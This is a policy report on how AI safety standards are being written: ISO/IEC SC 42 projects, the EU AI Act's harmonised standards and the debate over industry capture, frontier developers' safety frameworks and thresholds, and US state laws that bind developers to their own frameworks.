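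### What 50 standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi deliberately interviewed people who write formal standards, people in rival organisations and people who have to use the standards. This mix was sensible because people who write standards have an interest in more of them. Roberts and Ziosi's findings about institutions should apply to severe risks better than their findings about fairness do.

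Interviewees reported that few companies use international AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001. One reason was that the Frontier Model Forum (a group of frontier AI developers), the engineering consortium MLCommons and government AI institutes publish guidance or tests faster, and these can serve the same purpose. Some interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice.

Taking part in the committees takes a lot of time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid Big Tech representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Small companies and countries in the Global South were also underrepresented. Some interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence several countries' votes. If so,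 companies can get around ISO's main protection against corporate control, the rule that each country has only one vote, but the evidence is interviewees' perceptions rather than voting records.

The companies with the most influence on these standards may not be the ones building the strongest models. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the work on them, partly because its products don't need a shared standard to function. IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia appear on a 2024 member list for INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the American committee that mirrors SC 42. Intel and Nvidia had already opposed each other over the driving formula in IEEE 2846.

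Opening the process to more people also made an already slow process slower, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly sometimes reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi give the usual development time as 18 to 36 months. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 gave itself 36 months to amend its terminology standard and set publication for 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines "generative AI", a definition due for publication almost four years after ChatGPT appeared.

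Roberts and Ziosi rejected replacing the formal bodies altogether. Newer organisations had set the Internet's standards before ISO did, but Internet companies had to agree on standards for their networks to connect, while AI companies have less reason of their own to agree on strict safety rules. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that ISO's quicker routes would help, since these involve less scrutiny, risk corporate capture and are still slower than a consortium. They preferred to keep the formal bodies for settled matters and rely on faster partners for the rest.

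This division of labour is realistic about speed. Its serious weakness is that the leading-edge details include the tests and thresholds that decide whether a model passes, and several of the fastest partners that would write them are industry groups. The AVSC, the self-driving developers' own consortium, was also quick, and it had the least outside representation of the groups that wrote driving documents. Government institutes could write the details instead, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the formal bodies appeared weak.

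### Projects on frontier models in 2026

No title in ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 documents mentions frontier or general-purpose models. Several projects come close:

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI | Committee draft out for comment, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | Registered, with no committee draft, June 2026 |
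| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing systems that answer written prompts | Registered, with no committee draft, June 2026 |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications | As in the title | Preliminary, May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC NP 26200 | Evaluating open, general-purpose language models | Ballot on the proposal closed in December 2025 |

The project on testing prompt-based systems is the most interesting example of who writes the first draft. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reported that Singapore's government agencies proposed the project and based it on their own national testing tools. The project's editor, James Gealy, works for the AI safety organisation SaferAI and is also editing the preliminary project on AI safety, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). MLCommons is contributing its experience with benchmarks. None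 of the starting text seems to come from a frontier developer, whereas SaFAD and Intel's formula came from companies developing the technology. A standard for how to run a test would still not set a score that systems must reach.

The summary of the proposal on language models, published by the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, excludes proprietary models, which would leave out ChatGPT and Claude. The proposal was missing from ISO's list six months after the ballot closed. Another new project, on what data an AI incident report should contain, could eventually help outsiders count AI failures, as NHTSA's reporting order helped them count crashes.

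The most direct attempt at a frontier AI standard is American. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited technologists, researchers and policymakers to help INCITS write a standard for managing frontier AI risk. The head of the Frontier Model Forum endorsed the effort. By contrast, SC 42's 2025 business plan puts a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) at least five years away.

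## The European standards for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 has no legal force of its own. The European Union wanted AI standards with legal force, so it commissioned a separate set to support the AI Act, its main law on AI. These standards apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The first one gained legal effect in October 2026, well over a year behind schedule, and by then the delay had postponed the law too.

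### A request in 2023 and two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. As at ISO, national standards bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The Commission requested the standards before the AI Act was finished, so the experts spent more than a year drafting them without a final text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission issued a revised request in 2025 to match the final text.

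The subject was also unfamiliar. Harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Natalia Giorgi, a trade unionist on the committee: "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?"

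JTC 21 missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Neither delay can have surprised the people involved. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft for the Commission and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Problems that basic are hard to fix in two months. By April the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) was telling readers of its newsletter on the committee's work to expect delays (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)).

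### The October 2025 shortcut

European standards, like ISO's, normally go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on a faster route, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these for information and final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version.

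CEN and CENELEC defended the package by pointing out that every draft would still go to the working groups and to a public enquiry. They had also consulted the European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. People could still comment, but a comment is worth less if it can't change the text before publication. Companies would build their procedures around the first version and then have good reason to resist changes in the second.

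The first enquiry, on the quality management standard EN 18286, closed in January 2026. According to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, the draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and the share of the population they represent, and it drew 1,288 comments. Some were no doubt trivial, but if a few more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published the standard without answering any of them.

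Because the vote failed, the editor had to propose a response to every comment, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London for the comments still in dispute. The revised text then went through formal approval, according to a regularly updated post by the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, about six months after the enquiry closed.

The other main drafts were further behind. In February 2026 they stood as follows:

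| Draft | Subject | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Still in revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Still in revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
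| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, developed jointly with ISO/IEC | In public enquiry |

By the end of July, CEN and CENELEC had still published only one of the standards, EN 18286. It was probably the easiest to write, since committees have been writing quality management standards for decades. The technical disagreements are likely to be about accuracy, bias and data quality, and the drafts on those subjects were the least advanced.

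### How the delay moved the law

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, a few weeks after CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard. In 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the rules until standards and other support were available, as ETUC's December 2025 newsletter explained. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), moved the start to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, it moved the start to August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

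There was a fair case for waiting for the standards, because the AI Act requires a provider to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, and without a standard a small company would have had to guess what an authority would accept. But when a law's start date depends on its standards, companies on the committee that want the law to start later gain from slow drafting. This incentive isn't evidence that anybody stalled, and the subject was difficult enough to explain the delay.

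Regulation 157, the UN's motorway rule for automated cars, avoided this problem by setting its own following distance, so an unfinished ISO document couldn't delay it.

### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286 explains how to set up, maintain and improve one. The standard covers the AI system from design to retirement. A company that already has a quality management system for its sector, such as medical devices, can extend it.

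A presentation by BSI (2026), the British standards body, compares Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells training and certification, so it has some interest in finding gaps, but anyone with both texts can check the comparison. The last column gives examples for a company whose software ranks job applicants.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
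| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Decide how it will show that its software meets the law |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the company can select | Test this product's rankings before every release |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select | Record where its sample CVs came from and who is missing |
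| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Track how the software ranks real applicants |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Notify the authority if the software unlawfully screens out disabled people |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Name the person who answers a regulator's questions |

The most significant addition in Article 17 is that a company needs a procedure for reporting incidents to an authority. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can find a serious fault, record it properly and correct it without telling any authority.

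The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the Act's requirements anyway. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act. The Commission later ruled it out on the grounds that the two management systems have different overall objectives and define risk differently. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) states that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

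That contrast is slightly overstated, since ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess the impact on individuals and society. The missing procedures in BSI's table are a stronger reason. CEN and CENELEC were also planning to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but without special status under the Act.

### Whether any draft sets a number

EN 18286 is a process standard, so a limit on harm wouldn't belong in it. The drafts on risk, data and accuracy are more likely to contain one. ETUC's summaries of these drafts mention metrics for data quality, methods for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and requirements for accuracy and robustness, but no minimum score or maximum error rate. The working drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't rule out such a limit until each draft reaches its enquiry, and even then they may have to pay to read it. The German standards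 body, DIN (2026), sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80.

A universal accuracy figure would be hard to defend because one standard has to cover both software that marks exams and software that helps run a power grid. A universal figure in ISO/TS 5083 would be hard to defend for the same reason.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards should help somewhat, because it calls for reproducible tests with objectively verifiable results and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But a draft could specify exactly how to measure a hiring tool's error rate and still let the company decide what rate is good enough.

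Under the checklist, requirements on the product are also preferable to requirements on the company that makes it. EN 18286 consists almost entirely of requirements on the company, but the Commission has little ground to object, because Article 17 requires a standard of that kind.

### Two head counts of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. A few months later the committee surveyed its own members, and the two results suggest opposite conclusions.

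| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Searched online for people who said they took part | Sent members and observers a questionnaire |
| People counted | 143 | 146 of 195 eligible |
| Main result | 55% from corporations and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

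The Observatory found 54 people from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 people it counted fall outside these four groups. The method misses anyone who doesn't advertise their committee work, and consultants have more reason than most to advertise it.

The European Commission told the Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 that the Observatory found, the share from corporations and consultancies could have been from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 worked for.

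The survey has similar gaps. If all 49 people who didn't answer worked in industry, the non-industry share would be 38%. How each count treated consultants may matter even more. The Observatory grouped them with corporations, but a self-employed consultant answering the survey could reasonably tick "independent".

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, but in February 2026 it used the survey to argue that other groups made up more than half. On this evidence, nobody outside the committee can say whether industry has a majority.

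### What the insiders described

The Observatory's interviews are more informative than its count. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and then turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country. The rules allow this because a firm with offices in several countries can join each country's national body. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported the same practice in international AI standards, which makes these accounts more credible, although no voting records confirm them.

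The Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on the committee. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, explained why having several people there helps a company during drafting. Work often starts with no text and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

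Groups from outside industry also lead some of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group for EN 18286 and the risk management draft, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). No comparable group led a working group on any of the driving documents.

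But they have much less money and far fewer people. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and those sums have to cover standards on every subject. In slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC pointed out that the votes belong to 34 national members and that it doesn't have an expert for each. It can submit a formal opinion on a standard, but it said this right has "limited teeth".

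The best evidence against capture is that the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Hallensleben told the Observatory that global companies wanted European standards as close as possible to the international ones. Amazon and Microsoft already held certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, so accepting it would have suited them well. Its replacement, EN 18286, adds duties towards regulators. Large companies may still have softened individual clauses of EN 18286, but they did not get the least expensive result for themselves.

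### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it observes and reviews but does not draft the standards. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but the technical content belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

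It had a good objection to the proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules exclude people with a conflict of interest, so they would remove every company that sells AI. But publishing a list of affiliations would not exclude anyone. The IEEE also sells its standards, but it published minutes from the working group on driving assumptions that show what Intel and Nvidia each presented.

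CEN and CENELEC also sent a defence, saying that their website, LinkedIn group and newsletter with about 500 subscribers went beyond what they usually do for other standards. The newsletter covers the state of each draft, but it doesn't show who asked for a change.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, announced on 25 November 2026 that she had found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it subjects their work to "meaningful substantive review" before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

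The decision clears the Commission of mishandling its own role. It does not establish who has the most influence inside JTC 21, because Anjinho investigated the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her remit.

### What the presumption of conformity does

On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow the standard are now presumed to conform to Article 17's main requirements. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the parts of the law they cover.

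For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own conformity, without an outside body. Here the AI Act is closer to American self-certification of cars than to the EU's type approval. Unlike US law, however, EU law requires the provider to have the management system, so an authority that asks to see it should get it.

The Commission's review before citation is therefore the main public check on the text. The Commission decided to use its own staff for the review instead of outside consultants. Most of the officials who observe JTC 21 come from a unit that is also part of the reviewing team, so they know the drafts well. But they will also be judging texts they helped to steer, which could make a late refusal harder.

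After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. These procedures may change, since the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation in autumn 2026 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened public control over harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building material in Ireland, the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and that the Commission must therefore monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two groups that campaign for free access to the law had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the court found an overriding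 public interest in disclosing them.

On that reasoning, anyone should now be able to request a free copy of EN 18286 from the Commission. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. In the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The public can therefore read the finished standard but can't see how a particular clause got into it, which is what someone looking for capture would most need to know.

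If JTC 21 produces nothing usable, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. Once it was clear that the standards would miss August 2026, Karen Yeung, a law professor, urged the Commission to do so through a more open process, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no such plans but would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. It preferred to issue guidance in the meantime.

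That reluctance weakens the Commission's position. It can refuse to cite a poor standard, but unless it will write a replacement, refusing mostly means more delay. When it wanted numbers for automated cars in 2022, the Commission itself wrote them into a regulation, and it had years of research on braking and reaction times to draw on. It has much less research on what error rate is acceptable in a hiring tool, which may explain why it would rather wait for the committee.

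### Why frontier models fall outside

All ten areas in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them.

The standards cover products built with a model, but not the model itself. If a company uses a large language model to rank job applicants, its product is a high-risk system, and the company can use EN 18286 to show that it meets Article 17. The model's developer doesn't have to follow EN 18286, even if hundreds of such products depend on the model. JTC 21 was also not asked to decide how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for GPAI models, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

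## Frontier developers' own safety documents, 2023 to 2026

No European standard covers a frontier model itself, so the most detailed safety rules for one are usually its developer's own. Eleven companies wrote a single white paper on self-driving cars, SaFAD. Frontier AI instead has a dozen separate company policies, a series of reports from an industry group and, since June 2026, a project at an American standards body. California requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it, but each company still decides how dangerous a model may be.

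### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and stopping

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

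| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
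| Tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

Under its framework, for example, OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each one, the framework describes how the harm could happen and sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

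These safeguards depend on accurate tests, because a model that seems weak doesn't trigger them. If a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of five, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, but ten independent attempts would reveal it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries or letting it reason step by step, but thought it unlikely that they had seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

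The conditions for stopping vary a lot. Amazon, Naver and xAI state when they would hold back a release but not when they would halt development, while Magic and Nvidia do the reverse. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Each company normally decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

Most thresholds use words such as "meaningful" instead of numbers, although xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a partial exception. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would require an 81-fold gain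 (9 × 9). This threshold makes clear what to measure, though people could still dispute the measurements.

### What Anthropic loosened and tightened in 2026

Companies can revise their frameworks much faster than ISO can revise a standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last, version 3.4, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

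In February, version 3.0 loosened the policy's central promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

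That argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that they were more binding.

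Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. In April, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. Without such a request, outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information.

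About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is similar to what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks. A company can change a procedure it finds inconvenient. In 2024, after completing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It disclosed the lapse and explained that it wanted to avoid rushed tests. That reason is sensible, but a regulator might not have agreed to double the interval.

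Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The decision shows that a company can be more cautious than its written commitments require, but outsiders could not have forced Anthropic to pause.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its route to a standard

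Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The news list in the Forum's *Publications* records no later additions, so Nvidia and xAI, which have their own frameworks, do not appear to be members.

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five technical reports. Four of the reports, published between April and August 2025, cover capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and the fifth, from February 2026, covers cyber risks. Together they are the closest thing frontier AI has to SaFAD. But the Forum includes several of the leading developers, while Waymo and Cruise stayed out of the 2019 group that wrote SaFAD.

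The SaFAD companies applied to ISO two months after publishing, but the Frontier Model Forum has moved more slowly and less directly. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (September 2025) suggested changes to a planned testing standard, drawing on the consensus its members had reached through the technical reports. The Forum's director endorsed the American project on frontier AI risk (INCITS 594) and was due to chair a conference session about it in July 2026, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

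But ANSI does not say who proposed the project or what text it started from, so there is no public evidence that the Forum supplied the first draft. If the Forum's reports did become that draft, they would have a fairly direct path to ISO, because the same American committee takes part in SC 42.

The Forum also has competition. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry and based on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, to test the strongest models before release. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest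 in the matter, but his question about who gets to write the rules is the one Intel's rivals faced over IEEE 2846.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. In October *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the plan of the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, to develop practices with companies. The practices could later inform formal standards, but the institute isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

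### Five frameworks beside ISO's risk standards

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO's general risk guidance, its AI version (ISO/IEC 23894) and documents on product and medical-device safety.

| Step | What the standards ask of a company | What the five frameworks mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Define risk | State what it means, for example the probability and severity of harm | Leave the definition unstated |
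| Find risks | Search systematically, including for new ones | Start from a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Set limits | Decide how to measure likelihood and consequences | Describe a capability, often without explaining why the limit is there |
| Analyse risks | Combine several methods | Rely mainly on tests of the model |
| Reduce risks | Justify each measure and plan how to carry it out | List specific safeguards, with few details of how they will work in practice |

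A description of what a model can do isn't enough to determine how much risk it poses or whether that risk is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. On average, one would succeed every 1,000 years. A model that tripled everyone's chances would shorten that to about 333 years. Whether this counts as "significant" help depends on how many people an attack would kill and how much risk is acceptable.

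Ziosi and colleagues cite an explicit limit in aviation of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators can count flights and crashes, but nobody has a reliable count of people trying to make pathogens, so descriptive thresholds are defensible for now. Giving no reasons for them is harder to defend, because a company can explain a rough judgement even without a precise figure.

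The frameworks are ahead of the standards in other respects. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. Microsoft and Anthropic use a quick initial test to decide which models need deeper testing. Companies also name safeguards designed for AI, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. James Gealy, the second author, edits SC 42's preliminary project on AI safety, so the recommendation could reach ISO through him. Anthropic's 2026 policy already addresses some of the criticism by requiring its risk reports to cover the risk that remains after safeguards. The policy also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, much like the safety case in UL 4600. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree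 about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer third parties to judge.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is the main attempt to write common rules for frameworks. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including model developers, academics and civil-society groups. The experts delivered the final text in July 2025. Signatories that summer included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

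The safety chapter covers the strongest models, those with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework, identify and test for systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and protect the model from misuse and theft. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. These duties are more specific than most ISO/IEC 23894 guidance. Independent experts turned the companies' voluntary format into a common one.

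Signing the Code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the AI Act reserves for harmonised standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as a comparable practical tool. In a dispute, a signatory can use the Code as evidence of compliance but lacks the legal advantage a cited standard would give.

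The Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can judge whether a framework is good enough as well as whether it exists. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore has more power over a framework's content than any of the three American states with laws on the subject.

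### Three states that bind companies to their own documents

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. As METR quotes it, the law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer must describe its thresholds, its safeguards, and how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice. Developers might use the Forum's reports to meet that last requirement, although the law doesn't require them to adopt any of the reports.

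SB 53 lets the company set the threshold, so a lenient one can satisfy the law if the company publishes it and does what it promised. The company can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

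Even California's SB 53 binds companies less closely to their best-known policies than it seems to. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't necessarily breach the framework that California enforces.

| Law | Must a company publish a framework? | Who checks that it follows the framework? | Does the law set an acceptable level of risk? |
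|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | The attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | State authorities | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | State authorities, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by barring a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's and removed the ban. Its removal could be a sign of regulatory capture, since developers had lobbied against the bill, but the ban would also have been hard to enforce because there was no agreed way to measure "unreasonable risk". The amended law still requires companies to report serious incidents faster than California's does, within 72 hours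 instead of 15 days.

Illinois adds the most on enforcement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests it describes. There will be no audits until 2028, so it's too early to know how closely auditors will examine the tests themselves.

ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold every large developer's framework to minimum standards, which would fill the gap the states have left. It also wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, federal officials were already judging models without a published standard for developers to meet.

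### Following one threshold from company to law

A threshold for helping amateurs make biological or chemical weapons is a good one to follow because most of the large developers have one. In December 2025, four members of the Forum worded theirs as follows:

| Company | Who gets help | Compared with | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated in the threshold | "Significantly" |
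| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | People with medium skills, such as a science education | Not stated in the threshold | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |

The Forum published a brief on thresholds in February 2025, another on biosafety thresholds in May and a technical report on the subject in June, so its members were working on the problem together. Six months after the technical report, they still used different baselines and descriptions of the person receiving help, so the Forum had not produced a threshold that they all adopted.

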